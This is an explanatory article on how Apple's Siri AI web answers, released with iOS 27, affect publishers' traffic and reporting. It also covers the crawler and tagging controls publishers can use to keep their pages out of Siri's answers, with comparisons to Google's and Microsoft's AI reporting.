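# Siri AI's web answers and publishers' traffic after iOS 27

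## Siri AI and the exchange of content for clicks

Siri AI is a rebuilt version of Siri, the assistant on Apple's phones, tablets, computers and watches. Apple released it on 14 September 2026 with iOS 27, its new iPhone operating system, but still treats it as an unfinished beta. Users can ask Siri AI a general question, and an AI model writes an answer from information on the web. They see this "world-knowledge answer" before any browser opens.

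That last point matters to publishers, meaning anyone who runs a website that supplies information, from a national newspaper to a hobbyist's site about houseplants. Many of them depend on visits from search engines. On the day of the release, Rijo (2026) argued in *Apple ships Siri AI today but not in the EU or China*, an article for the marketing trade publication PPC Land, that publishers had gained a new place where people read answers drawn from the web, but that Apple reports no clicks for it. How much this could hurt publishers depends on what search engines have given them until now and on how many people can use the new assistant.

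### Pages in return for visitors

A search engine's crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, copies the pages it finds, and the search engine builds an index from the copies. When someone types a query, the engine ranks the matching pages and shows a list of links, usually with a title and a line or two of text from each page. Search engines have generally not paid publishers for this use, but publishers allow it because the list brings them visitors. No contract fixes the terms. A publisher can block the crawler, but it then loses its place in the results, and the search company can redesign its results page at any time.

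Impressions and clicks are two counts that describe the publisher's side of the exchange. An impression is one display of a page's link or content to a user, whether or not the user acts on it. A click is a visit that begins when a user follows a link. If a search engine shows a recipe page 1,000 times in a week and 30 people follow the link, the page has had 1,000 impressions and 30 clicks.

Only the clicks earn publishers money directly. Most advertisers on websites pay according to how often their ads appear or are clicked, so a page that nobody opens earns nothing. In an invented example, a small site earns $20 per thousand page views and gets 10,000 search visits a month. If each visitor opens 1.5 pages on average, those visits produce 15,000 page views and $300. Losing a third of them would cut the site's income by $100 a month without reducing the cost of researching and writing its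 pages. The effect on subscriptions may come later, because the small minority of search visitors who end up paying first return a few times and perhaps sign up for a newsletter.

Publishers also want to know where their visitors come from. When a user follows a link, the browser normally sends the new site a referrer, which identifies the site the user came from. Publishers can use this to distinguish visits from Google and visits from Facebook. If the referrer is missing, analytics software usually counts the visit as direct traffic, the category that also includes visits from people who typed in the address.

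The exchange of content for clicks had weakened well before Siri AI. Search engines have for years shown some answers, such as the weather, a currency conversion or a football score, on the results page itself. If the user doesn't click through to any outside website, the search is called a zero-click search. Google then extended the practice to questions that need a paragraph or more, through AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries shown with the usual links on some results pages, and AI Mode, a conversational search in which an AI answer replaces the usual list of results. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, more than two years before Siri AI came out, which is one reason most research on AI answers and web traffic is about Google.

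### What Apple released

Apple first showed Siri AI on 8 June 2026, at its annual developer conference. In a press release that day, Apple (2026) promised up-to-date answers from the web "on virtually any topic". Its examples included the timing of a solar eclipse and the date of a musician's local concert. After reading an answer, users can ask follow-up questions, as in a chatbot.

Besides answering questions from the web, Siri AI can search a user's messages, emails and photos, carry out tasks inside apps, and answer questions about whatever is on the screen. These other functions mostly matter less to publishers. In one of Apple's examples, which Rijo recounts, a user is looking at a sports team's website and Siri copies the upcoming home fixtures into a calendar. The user has already visited the team's site by then, whereas a world-knowledge answer may never lead to a visit.

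Apple has made Siri AI easy to open. An iPhone user can say "Hey Siri", press the side button, or swipe down from the Dynamic Island, the cut-out at the top of newer iPhone screens. On iPads and Macs, Siri AI is built into Spotlight, so the search box people already use to find files and apps now takes general questions too. Users can also reach it through an Apple Watch, AirPods or a car's display. A new Siri app saves past conversations and syncs them across a user's devices. Rijo considers the app a structural change because conversations with Siri used to disappear when they ended, and users can now search and resume them. That seems right, and it gives people another reason to ask Siri their next question instead of using a search engine.

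Siri AI runs on Apple's own models, which Apple developed with help from Google. Some run on the device, and the larger ones run on Apple's servers under a system called Private Cloud Compute. Apple says this system neither stores users' personal data nor exposes it to Apple. Apple did not name Google in the June press release, but Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) attributes the overhaul to a partnership between the two companies, and Rijo (2026), in *Apple ships Siri AI to EU Macs but not to EU iPhones*, describes Apple's models as created with Google's Gemini technology. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports more specifically that Apple used Gemini, Google's family of AI models, in training the models that power Siri AI.

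Gemini's role in training Siri AI's models does not mean that Siri AI works like Google Search. The two may differ in which pages their answers draw on, how they display those pages and how often users tap through. The shared link to Gemini is therefore not enough reason to apply findings about AI Overviews to Siri AI.

### One question by two routes

Apple's examples of typical questions for Siri AI include one about the best local coffee spot in an unfamiliar city. Suppose a woman has just got off a train in Leeds and wants to know the answer.

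If she searches the ordinary way, she opens a browser and types her question. Google will probably show her a map with a few cafés and their ratings, and below it links to a city guide, a local newspaper's list of favourites and a forum thread. It may also show an AI Overview. Each link she is shown counts as an impression for its page. If she opens the newspaper's list, the newspaper gets a click, the referrer shows that she came from Google, the ads load, and she sees a sign-up box for a weekly food newsletter. But she might instead pick the nearest café with a good rating from the map and put the phone away. That is a zero-click search, and the newspaper earns nothing from it.

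With Siri AI, she holds down the side button and asks aloud. The assistant gathers information from the web, and a model writes a recommendation. She asks which of the places opens before eight and gets a second answer, without ever seeing a page of results. The newspaper gets a visit only if the answer links to its list and she taps the link. If she doesn't, its reporter's judgement may still have gone into the recommendation, but Apple has no report from which the newspaper could learn that its list was used.

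Rijo says that questions like this one are commercial and historically produced a click. That is partly true of the coffee question, since the map already kept some of those users on Google's page. It is doubtful for a football score, another of Apple's examples, because search engines have long shown the score at the top of the results. A publisher loses a visit to Siri AI only when the user would otherwise have searched and clicked. Some questions to Siri replace a search that would have ended at the map, and others would never have been typed into a search engine. Even a full count of Siri's answers, if Apple published one, would therefore not show how many visits publishers had lost.

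### Who can get the answers

iOS 27 runs on the iPhone 11 and later models, according to BGR's *iOS 27 Release Date*, but Siri AI needs a device that supports Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features as a whole. Apple's release notes, which 9to5Mac's *iOS 27* reprints, limit Siri AI on phones to the iPhone 15 Pro, the 15 Pro Max and all models from the iPhone 16 on. Someone with an iPhone 14 or a standard iPhone 15 can install iOS 27 but will not get the new assistant. Apple also lists every Mac and iPad with an M1 chip or later, the cheaper MacBook Neo, the latest iPad mini, the Vision Pro headset, and recent watches when an eligible iPhone is nearby.

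Language and age limits narrow the audience further. Siri AI began in English only, with French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish due in October, and on 26 October Apple announced that it was available in more languages. Children under 13 cannot use it. The release notes describe the new Siri as "rolling out to users", which suggests that not everyone received it on the first day. The rollout was still going on seven weeks later. On a call with investors on 2 November, quoted in Six Colors' *He admit it!* (2026), Apple's chief financial officer, Kevan Parekh, spoke of the costs to come "as we continue to roll out Siri AI to more customers". He may have meant new languages, new phones or a gradual release to existing owners.

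Apple also limits how much each person can ask, though nobody outside the company knows the limit. Before the launch, MacRumors (2026) reproduced fine print in which Apple warned of future usage limits on Siri AI and other features. A user who reaches a limit has to wait for a time-out to end. The limits vary with the feature, the complexity of the request and the load on the system, and Apple will sell extra access. Lilian Rincon, an Apple vice-president, said in remarks reported by 9to5Mac that the limits exist because some features depend on powerful models on Apple's servers. By November, according to Six Colors, Apple was allowing some customers more daily use based on their plan for iCloud+, its paid storage subscription. Generous limits would hardly affect someone who asks three questions a day, but heavy users would go back to the browser if the limits were tight.

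### The European Union and China

Siri AI is unavailable in one large market and only partly available in another. Apple has not released Siri AI or the other new Apple Intelligence features in China. Apple says it is working through regulatory requirements, but it has given no release date.

People in the European Union can use Siri AI on a Mac or Vision Pro, but at launch they could not use it on an iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to open certain services to competitors. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), the company argues that regulators read the law as requiring it to give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data, and control over other apps, as soon as Siri AI becomes available. Apple says it proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, that would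 let other assistants safely use the same functions, and offered to introduce it over 18 months while Siri AI was already available. The company says the European Commission rejected this and all of Apple's other proposals.

The Commission, however, denied that the law blocks Siri AI and attributed the delay to a decision by Apple, as Europa Press' *La Comisión Europea niega que la DMA bloquee Siri AI* (2026) reported the next day. In August, Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, pointed to a question-and-answer page from the Commission that also contradicts Apple's version. On 30 June, Apple's then chief executive, Tim Cook, had held a video call with the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen. Stanciuc (2026) reported the call under the headline *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, but the exclusion was still in place when iOS 27 came out in September.

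Siri AI is available on Macs in the EU because, as Rijo points out, the EU has designated iOS, iPadOS and Safari under the Digital Markets Act but not the Mac's operating system. It is unavailable on the watch there because the watch needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI. Apple's main press release of 8 June included EU watch owners among those who would have access, but Apple ruled them out in its statement on the Digital Markets Act the same day. A publisher in Munich may therefore have a reader who gets answers from Siri AI on her Mac but still has to search the web on her iPhone.

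### A billion phones

Rijo wrote that the new assistant "sits on the lock screen of a billion phones". Apple publishes no figure that would directly check this claim. In its results for the quarter that ended on 26 September, Apple (2026) said that its installed base of active devices had reached a new high in every major product category, but it gave no figures for the installed base or the use of Siri AI. It also does not publish unit sales, which outsiders could use to count the eligible phones.

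Adoption figures for iOS 27 give a rough test of Rijo's figure of a billion phones with Siri AI. *iOS 27 přebírá vedení. Na většině iPhonů už vystřídal předchozí generaci* (Vaculík, 2026), a Czech article based on data from the analytics company TelemetryDeck, puts iOS 27's share at 60.7% on 3 December, up 24.3 percentage points in about a month. At that share, a billion phones would have iOS 27 only if about 1.65 billion iPhones were in use. At the early November share of about 36%, the total would have to be about 2.75 billion. These calculations also assume that every phone with iOS 27 can run Siri AI, which is not true of older models or of iPhones in China and 27 European countries. The percentages are approximate, since TelemetryDeck's *iOS Minor Versions Market Share in 2026* (2026) counts iPads together with iPhones, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size. A billion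 may be a fair round number for all iPhones, but it is too high for phones with Siri AI, and it was far too high when Rijo wrote it, hours after the public release of iOS 27.

The true number is nevertheless growing as people install iOS 27 and replace older phones, though the audience is spread unevenly across countries and languages. An English-language site with mostly American readers has been exposed to Siri's answers since the first day. A German newspaper is much less exposed for now because most of its readers live where iPhones do not have the assistant, and German was not among the languages Apple planned for October.

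## PPC Land's claim and what a website can measure

An English-language site with mostly American readers may have been supplying Siri AI with answers since 14 September, but its owner cannot look up how many. In PPC Land, Rijo mainly complains that this number is missing, though readers could easily infer more from the article than that.

### Rijo's argument

After noting that Apple's sample questions used to produce clicks, Rijo turns to where the answers come from. Siri AI draws on pages copied by Apple's crawler, Applebot, and Apple was expanding this operation in the months before the release. In June it rewrote its Applebot documentation to state formally that it may train its models on crawled pages. In a single update in August, it nearly tripled its published list of the internet addresses Applebot uses, adding 4,656 for a total of 7,056. Apple has not explained the increase.

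Publishers continue to supply pages, but Rijo writes that they don't get "the other half of the exchange". Apple gives them no count of impressions in Siri's answers, no report of the questions people asked, and no dashboard of the answers that cite their pages. He contrasts this with Microsoft and Google, which both offer some data of this kind. He also cites an experiment with 1,065 Chrome users as evidence that Google's AI Overviews reduce visits to websites.

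Calling reports half of the exchange slightly overstates their importance, since publishers wanted visitors in return. But without an impression count, a publisher can hardly judge whether the visitors it gets are a fair return, whether to block Apple, or what to ask for if Apple offers to pay.

### Three different claims about clicks

In the article's subheading, Rijo writes that publishers "gain an answer surface that reports no clicks at all". A hurried reader could take this to mean that Siri AI sends websites no visitors, or that it takes away visitors they used to have, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

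Only Apple can give publishers a report of clicks from Siri. The trade publication Search Engine Journal found no tool for this in June, when Apple first showed the assistant, and Rijo found none in September. Search Engine Journal also noted in June that Apple had not said what referrer, if any, a visit from Siri would carry. No announcement of a tool had surfaced by early December, but Apple could introduce one quietly. The only mention of source links that Search Engine Journal found in Apple's June material was on a support page about Applebot, which few people besides website managers would read.

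The same support page suggests that Siri sends some clicks to websites, since Apple writes there that answers "may include links to sources and websites used to help generate the answer". In June, the search consultancy Near Media also wrote in *Siri AI, Z-Click 68%, Gemini + GBP, AI Liability, Siri Search* that Siri AI cites its sources and lets users click through. Both descriptions predate the release, so they don't establish how often people see a link. But if Siri shows any links, some people will tap them, and Rijo never says otherwise.

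Publishers care most about the claim that Siri reduces clicks, but it is also the hardest to check because it depends on what users would have done without Siri AI. An assistant could send a site hundreds of visitors a month and still reduce its traffic if those people and many others would otherwise have arrived through a search engine. Rijo's evidence for this claim comes from Google. It gives reason to suspect that Siri has a similar effect, but he has no data on Siri itself.

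The article therefore supports the claim that Siri reports no clicks, and leaves the other two open.

### What Google and Microsoft tell publishers

Google Search Console is a free tool that shows site owners how their pages perform in Google Search. In *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (3 June 2026), Google announced separate reports for its AI features, available at first to a limited group of sites. The reports showed how often a site's pages appeared in features such as AI Overviews and AI Mode, which pages appeared, and when, in which countries and on which devices people saw them. Search Console had already included these appearances in a site's overall totals, but owners could not separate them.

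Rijo writes that Google extended the reports to every site on 31 August while withholding data on clicks and queries. "Every site" is a slight overstatement. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More* quotes Google's John Mueller as saying that the rollout had not yet reached every domain and that Google shows the report only if there is enough data, so a small site may still see nothing.

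Rijo was right that clicks were missing, but Google has since started adding them. *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026) reports that on 2 November Google said it had nothing to announce about further AI data, although a date for complying with UK rules was approaching. Google announced the change on 1 December in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026). Site owners can now see how many times people clicked through from an AI feature, and the click-through rate (clicks divided by impressions).

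Google is also introducing "query groups", which sort people's questions into topics, but it will not show the individual questions. Google says so many of them are unique that publishing them would conflict with its privacy rules, according to Schwartz (2026) in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*. Schwartz presents the groups as part of the December release, while Southern (2026), in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*, describes them as still to come.

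Microsoft moved earlier, adding a report called AI Performance to Bing Webmaster Tools, its equivalent of Search Console, in February 2026. The marketing agency ROI Revolution says the report shows the queries and pages for which a site appears in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and in partner services. Another agency, Rank My Business (2026), pointed out in June that it did not include clicks. Rijo adds that Microsoft has also built citation reporting into Clarity, its free tool for studying how visitors use a website.

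| What a site owner can see | Siri AI | Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode | Microsoft's Copilot and partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the site appears | No | Yes, from June 2026 | Yes, from February 2026 |
| Which pages appear | No | Yes | Yes |
| What people asked | No | Topics only, announced December 2026 | Yes |
| Clicks | No | Yes, from December 2026 | No, as of June 2026 |

Apple is therefore further behind than it was when Rijo wrote. If Apple objects that reporting on Siri's answers would compromise users' privacy, it might be able to report them by query group, or give only the number of answers that used each page, which would reveal even less. Apple may already keep that count, since it would need it to pay any publisher according to use.

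### The limits of Google's figures

Publishers can now use Search Console to test Google's claims about its AI features. In the December announcement, which Schwartz quotes, Google said that these features send billions of clicks to the web every week, and that half of the sites with daily impressions in them get a higher click-through rate from them than from Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, checked the websites he had access to and found that most did not get a higher rate. He says they are not a fair sample of the web, so Google may well be right. Still, he could check the claim within hours of the announcement, and nobody outside Apple could do the same for a claim about Siri.

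Google's help page *Generative AI performance report (Search)* defines an impression as the showing of a link to the site, so an AI answer that draws on a page without linking to it is not counted. If one answer links to two pages from the same site, Google counts one impression in the site's total but credits each page separately in the breakdown by page, so the page figures may not add up to the site's total.

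It is also unclear what counts as a click from an AI feature. An AI Overview sometimes contains a Top Stories box, a row of news headlines that Google has long shown in ordinary results. Wilson-Beales notes that Google doesn't say in its help pages whether the AI report includes clicks on those headlines. If it does, a newspaper might credit the AI summary with visits that came from the headlines.

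The larger limitation, which he also points out, is that the reports can't show how much traffic AI has displaced. Google can count the people who clicked in an AI Overview, but not those who would have clicked on an ordinary link if the AI Overview had not been there. A similar Apple report would show how many clicks Siri sends without showing whether Siri reduces the total.

### Visits that arrive without a label

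Without help from Apple, a publisher has to rely on its own analytics software, and so mostly on the referrer, which identifies the page a visitor came from. The referrer is often missing when the link is in an app, because the app passes the address to a browser, which opens it with no previous page.

SearchPilot (2026), a company that runs search experiments for websites, compiled a table in mid-2026 of the referrer information that different AI services pass to websites. Clicks on ChatGPT's website normally arrive with a referrer that names ChatGPT, but taps in its phone app arrive without one, so analytics software files them under direct traffic. The same happens with the phone app for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and with about 91% of visits from Google's Gemini app. The phone apps for Perplexity, an AI search service, are the exception and pass a referrer in about 70% of sessions.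 These percentages are rough, because SearchPilot compiled the table from other companies' findings, partly with AI agents, and advises readers to verify the details.

The table does not include Siri. People use Siri through the operating system and an app, which makes it more like ChatGPT's phone app than ChatGPT's website. Visits from Siri therefore seem more likely to arrive without a referrer, unless Apple decides otherwise. Apple could also label the links themselves. OpenAI adds a short tag to the web addresses in ChatGPT's citations so analytics software can recognise the source from the address alone.

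Even a labelled visit might lose its label, because Apple has strengthened the privacy protections in its Safari browser. *iOS 26 update increases direct traffic*, published by the analytics company Parse.ly in January 2026, reports that about 20% of sessions from earlier iPhone systems came without a referrer. With iOS 26, the average rose to about 65%. Parse.ly attributes the rise to a Safari feature that stops known fingerprinting scripts, which identify a device by its particular settings, from reading the referrer and parts of the web address. It says the feature can sometimes affect tracking tags too.

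For a site with 10,000 monthly visits from iPhones, a change of that size would move 4,500 visits into direct traffic even if no reader behaved differently. A publisher who sees direct traffic climb after September 2026 therefore can't conclude that Siri is sending visitors. If iOS 27 keeps the same protection, someone who skipped iOS 26 and installs iOS 27 on a recent iPhone gets Siri AI and the stricter Safari on the same day, and their effects on traffic would be very hard to separate.

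A publisher's server logs may show referrers that its analytics software has missed. Parse.ly quotes Apple's browser engineers as describing a limit on what scripts can read, which suggests that Safari may still send the referrer to the website's own server. The logs would help identify visits from Siri only if Siri passes a referrer.

### Why Applebot's visits do not count answers

A server log is a website's record of every request for a page, with the time, the address the request came from and the name of the program that made it. Applebot's requests include its name, so a publisher can easily count them, but that count is not a reliable measure of how much Siri uses the site.

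Applebot requests a page once, and Apple keeps a copy. When someone later asks Siri a question, Apple can answer from that copy without contacting the website, so nothing is added to the website's log. Counting Applebot's visits therefore doesn't measure how often Siri uses a page, because one visit may supply a thousand answers or none. Even if Apple fetched some pages at the moment of a question, it could reuse the same copy for the next person who asked.

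Applebot also collects pages for search in Spotlight and Safari, and Apple may use them to train models. A site can't tell from an ordinary log entry which of these uses a visit will serve. A crawler may also return often because a page changes often. The thousands of addresses Apple added in August could bring a site more Applebot visits, or the same number from unfamiliar addresses, with no change in what Siri's users see.

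The log still shows whether Applebot has requested a page. If it has, Apple probably has a copy that Siri could use, and if it never has, Siri is unlikely to be drawing on that page directly.

### A thousand answers and twenty taps

Suppose a small gardening site has a page on why the leaves of a peace lily turn yellow. In October, Siri AI uses the page in 1,000 answers, all of which link to it, and 20 people tap the link. Siri passes no referrer and adds no tag. Applebot requests the page six times that month. Without Siri, the site would have had 900 direct visits that month.

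The server log contains six requests from Applebot and 20 from ordinary browsers on Apple devices, with nothing to connect those 20 to Siri. The analytics software counts the 20 as direct traffic, raising the total from 900 to 920. An increase of about 2% is too small to notice in a figure that varies from month to month. The owner can't see that Siri gave 1,000 answers, that 980 of them led to no visit, what people asked, or whether the advice was right. Her recorded visits would be the same if Siri had given 10,000 answers and people had tapped through 20 times.

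A report like Google's would show her 1,000 impressions, 20 clicks, a click-through rate of 2% and perhaps a topic such as houseplant care. One like Microsoft's, as it stood in June, would show the 1,000 appearances and the queries but not the clicks. A Google-style report would count an answer as an impression only if it showed a link. If only 400 of the answers had done so, the report would put the click-through rate at 5% and leave out the other 600, although Siri had used her page in those too.

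She could not tell from these figures whether Siri had reduced her traffic, because Apple would count 1,000 answers and 20 taps in either case. If 300 of the 1,000 people would otherwise have searched on Google, and 45 of them would have opened her page, she has lost 25 visits. If most of them would not have bothered to search, and only eight would have reached her site, she has gained 12.

She might see the lost searches in Search Console as a drop in Google impressions, because her page no longer appears in Google's results for people who ask Siri instead. But impressions would also fall if fewer people had sick peace lilies that month, or if Google had moved her page down the results. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to compare people who use Siri AI with similar people who don't.

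## How web pages reach Siri's answers and how publishers can keep them out

The owner of the peace lily page can't find out how often Siri uses it, but she can stop Siri from using it. Apple explains how on "About Applebot", a support page for people who run websites. Apple rewrote the support page on 8 June 2026, the day it first showed Siri AI, and added a sentence in early September.

A developer noticed Applebot in his server logs in November 2014, according to PPC Land, and Apple confirmed the following May that it was crawling the web for Siri and Spotlight. Apple had let publishers opt out of training since June 2024, and confirmed in a research paper that July that it trained on pages from Applebot, though Rijo treats Apple's statement about training as news from June 2026. The important addition in June 2026 was Apple's statement that its models may draw on crawled pages when they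 write an answer, along with a way for publishers to refuse.

Schwartz (2026) reported on 7 September, in *Applebot-Extended Are Not Considered In Ranking For Search*, that Apple does not consider a site's rules for Applebot-Extended when it ranks search results. He guessed that Apple wanted to clarify this before iOS 27 came out.

### From the crawl to the answer

Applebot requests a page and may load it in a browser to get any text that scripts add. If the site blocks Applebot from loading those scripts, the page it gets may be incomplete. Apple says its search may rank the collected pages by user engagement, relevance to the search terms, links from other pages, the user's approximate location and page design, but it doesn't say how much each factor counts.

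Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, described the later steps to reporters in June, and 9to5Mac published his remarks in *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*. Software on the device decides whether a request needs one of the larger models on Apple's servers. If the question is about current events or general knowledge, Apple "grounds" the answer in its World Knowledge Service, which it has built up over many years. Grounding means giving the model relevant text when the question is asked, so that it doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. A model can therefore use a newspaper's front page from that morning in an answer even if Apple never trained it on the newspaper's articles.

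Apple has disclosed little about how it gets from crawling a page to using it in one of Siri's answers. It hasn't said what the World Knowledge Service contains besides Applebot's pages, how the service chooses pages for a particular answer, or whether the ranking factors for search also apply there. It also hasn't said whether it ever fetches a page when a user asks a question.

Whether Siri AI uses Google's search index is also slightly unclear. Federighi said that Apple doesn't use Google Search "or anything like that as the foundation of our system". In July, Christopher Lara, who manages organic search at the office-supplies retailer Staples, wrote more flatly in *How Siri AI Could Change Search* (2026) that Siri AI uses its own web index and not Google's, though he could not have established this from the answers he tested. Federighi was listing Google products that Apple does without,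 so he probably meant that Apple doesn't use Google's index at all. But his wording doesn't rule out Apple filling gaps from another source, in which case a publisher that had blocked Applebot could still appear in Siri's answers.

### What each control does

Website owners put most of their instructions for crawlers in robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on the site. To block Applebot completely, an owner adds the lines `User-agent: Applebot` and `Disallow: /`. Applebot then stops collecting the site's pages, and the site disappears from search in Spotlight, Siri and Safari.

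The same two lines with `Applebot-Extended` as the name keep the site out of training for Apple's AI, but Siri can still answer from its pages. Applebot still fetches the pages, since Applebot-Extended is not a separate crawler. Apple checks the rule when it decides how it may use them.

Few website owners had used even this control when researchers last counted, in August 2024. An analysis by Originality AI and Dark Visitors, cited by PPC Land, found the rule on 6% to 7% of high-traffic websites. The journalist Ben Welsh found that 25% of 1,167 news sites had the rule, while 53% blocked OpenAI's crawler. Both counts predate Siri AI by two years, so the shares may well be higher now.

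A page's owner can keep it out of world-knowledge answers by adding a nosnippet tag to its code: `<meta name="applebot" content="nosnippet">`. Replacing `applebot` with `robots` extends the instruction to other search engines. For PDFs and images, which can't contain the tag, the server can send the instruction with the file. The tag also removes the page's description from Apple's search results, leaving only the title, which gives readers less reason to open the page.

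Publishers with subscribers can also mark a page as paywalled by setting `isAccessibleForFree` to `false` in its structured data, a machine-readable description of the page. Apple says such a page can still appear in search but won't be used in answers. It mentions no title-only rule for these pages, so a subscription site may avoid the main drawback of nosnippet, but a free site can't honestly mark its pages this way.

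The mark has to cover the whole page because Apple ignores markup for separate sections. A newspaper that marks only its paywalled paragraphs may therefore get no protection. The mark also doesn't stop Apple from using the page for training. To block that, a publisher still needs a rule for Applebot-Extended.

Apple's statements about paywalls are hard to reconcile. Apple says on its page about Applebot and privacy rights that Applebot does not crawl sites protected by a paywall, yet it has a rule for paywalled pages in its search results. The rule may matter most for sites that give each reader a few free articles a month, where a crawler might see the full text.

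| The site's instructions | In Apple's search? | Available for training? | Available for Siri's answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules or tags at all | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Applebot-Extended disallowed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Applebot-Extended disallowed and the page tagged nosnippet | Yes, title only | No | No |
| Applebot disallowed | No | No | No |

The table describes pages that Applebot collects after the owner has set the rules. Apple doesn't say how quickly it acts on a new instruction or what it does with older copies, and a new rule can't remove a page from a model that Apple has already trained. Applebot must also be able to fetch a page to find a nosnippet tag on it, so if an owner blocks Applebot and adds the tag on the same day, Applebot won't see the tag.

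### Rules written for other crawlers

Many robots.txt files don't mention Applebot. If such a file mentions Googlebot, Google's main crawler, Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot. If that file keeps Googlebot out of the site's archive, it keeps Applebot out too.

The rule can also let Applebot in by accident. Suppose an owner allows Googlebot and disallows every crawler she hasn't named. She probably thinks that only Google can copy her site, but Applebot will follow Googlebot's rule and copy it too. PPC Land's (2026) analysis of the June changes adds that the fallback does not extend to Applebot-Extended, so this owner would also have allowed training. Apple doesn't say this explicitly, but it is the natural reading because the fallback is about which pages Applebot fetches, and Applebot-Extended fetches none.

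Some sites may block Applebot through a setting at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites and can block crawlers before they reach them. In August, PPC Land's *Apple adds 4,656 IP addresses to Applebot crawler in one update* (2026) reported that from 15 September Cloudflare would block Applebot for customers who had chosen to block training crawlers. Cloudflare applies a customer's strictest setting to a crawler with several purposes, and Apple says it may train on what Applebot collects. Customers who only want to refuse training could therefore lose their place in Apple's search, though a rule for Applebot-Extended would have been enough to refuse it.

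### The new crawler addresses

Websites can use Apple's published list of IP addresses to distinguish Applebot from impostors. The London consultancy Merj noticed that Apple had expanded the list from 2,400 addresses to 7,056 in August. All the new addresses are in a single range, which suggests that Apple assigned them together. Ryan Siddle, who is associated with Merj, wrote on LinkedIn that "something big might be about to happen", and Siri AI came out four weeks later.

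The timing makes a connection plausible, but the list does not show that Applebot visits more pages than before. One machine can use many addresses, several machines can share one, and some addresses may be unused. PPC Land makes the first two points but still concludes that Apple intends to spread its requests more widely. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, since Apple might be holding the addresses in reserve. The only sign of heavier crawling PPC Land found was an anonymous comment reporting about 4,000 Applebot visits in a day. Applebot also started from a low base. Googlebot reached almost 15 times as many different pages as Applebot, according to Cloudflare figures reported in January.

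A site that admits only known addresses and still uses Apple's older, shorter list may turn away Applebot visits from two-thirds of the addresses Apple now publishes. The site may then drop out of Siri's answers without its owner intending it. The new list is also incomplete, because it omits the address Apple gives as an example of genuine Applebot traffic. Looking up the name registered for an address is more reliable, since Applebot's should end in applebot.apple.com.

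### Google's opt-out and the UK's rules

Until this year, Google offered publishers a choice much like Apple's. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* explains that the company's older snippet controls also apply to AI Overviews, and that Google-Extended covers the training of its Gemini models. A publisher could stay out of AI Overviews only by giving up some of the description that helped its ordinary links attract clicks.

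Google has since announced a test of a Search Console switch that removes a site from AI Overviews and AI Mode, both as a link and as material for the answers, in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. Google says that it won't use this choice in ranking and that sites that opt out will get no visits or impressions from those features. Every site is included unless its owner opts out. The switch became available worldwide on 31 August, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* (2026).

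Apple's control is finer because publishers can tag individual pages. Google's switch applies to a whole property, meaning a site as its owner has registered it in Search Console. But Google's switch does less harm to a site's ordinary results, which can keep their descriptions. Google also promises not to penalise those who use it, whereas Apple's September promise about ranking covers Applebot-Extended but not nosnippet.

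Google made these changes under pressure from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator. On 3 June 2026, the CMA imposed duties on Google, which are recorded in its *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026). Google must let publishers withhold their content from AI training and from AI answers, both in search and in other services such as the Gemini assistant. It must not lower publishers in the search results for refusing. It must also credit its sources clearly, give users a way to reach them, and report impressions and clicks.

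Google had until 3 December to comply, according to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), and has another three months to add a control for single pages. It began reporting clicks on 1 December. No CMA finding on whether Google has done enough had appeared by 5 December.

Some publishers wanted Google to use a separate crawler for AI, which they could block without leaving search, but SISTRIX's *Google must report AI search data in UK* reports that the regulator rejected the idea. Publishers must therefore let Google copy their pages and trust it to respect their choice afterwards, as they already do with Apple.

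These duties do not apply to Apple, because the authority has designated it as having special market power in mobile platforms but not in search. *The Tiger Awakes*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes the commitments Apple gave in February 2026, which concern how it treats apps and their developers. Publishers will get Google's terms from Apple only if a regulator makes a new decision or Apple changes its mind.

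### What a publisher gains by opting out

In the less favourable version of the peace lily example, the page gained 20 visits a month from Siri but lost 45 from Google. If the owner now tags the page nosnippet, she loses the 20 visits but doesn't regain the 45, because Siri can answer from one of the many other pages about yellow leaves. At the example's rate of 45 visits per 300 searches, about 133 people a month would have to give up on Siri and search Google to replace the 20 visits, which seems unlikely for such an ordinary question.

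Opting out doesn't undo the harm Siri may do to a site's traffic, because most of that harm comes from Siri answering the question, whichever sites it uses. If every gardening site opted out, Siri could answer few questions about peace lilies and people would go back to searching, but no single owner can make that happen.

A publisher is in a stronger position when it has information that no other site has. If only one local newspaper has reported that the council will close a swimming pool, Siri may have no other source, and a reader who wants to know more may look for the story. The newspaper can lose this advantage within hours if other sites summarise its report. A study by the marketing company BuzzStream, published in April and cited by PPC Land, found that blocking AI crawlers rarely stops AI systems from citing a publisher, partly because they can find its work through older indexes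 or search results.

PPC Land also cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that used robots.txt to block AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. A nosnippet tag for Applebot alone is a much narrower restriction, so publishers that use one to stay out of Siri's answers could lose far less traffic.

A large site could measure part of the effect by tagging a random half of several thousand similar pages for Applebot only, then comparing the two halves' total visits from Apple devices after a few months. It wouldn't need to know which visits came from Siri. The test would show whether the tag gains or loses visits overall, but not how much traffic both halves have lost to Siri. The gardening site has only one relevant page, so it is too small for this test.

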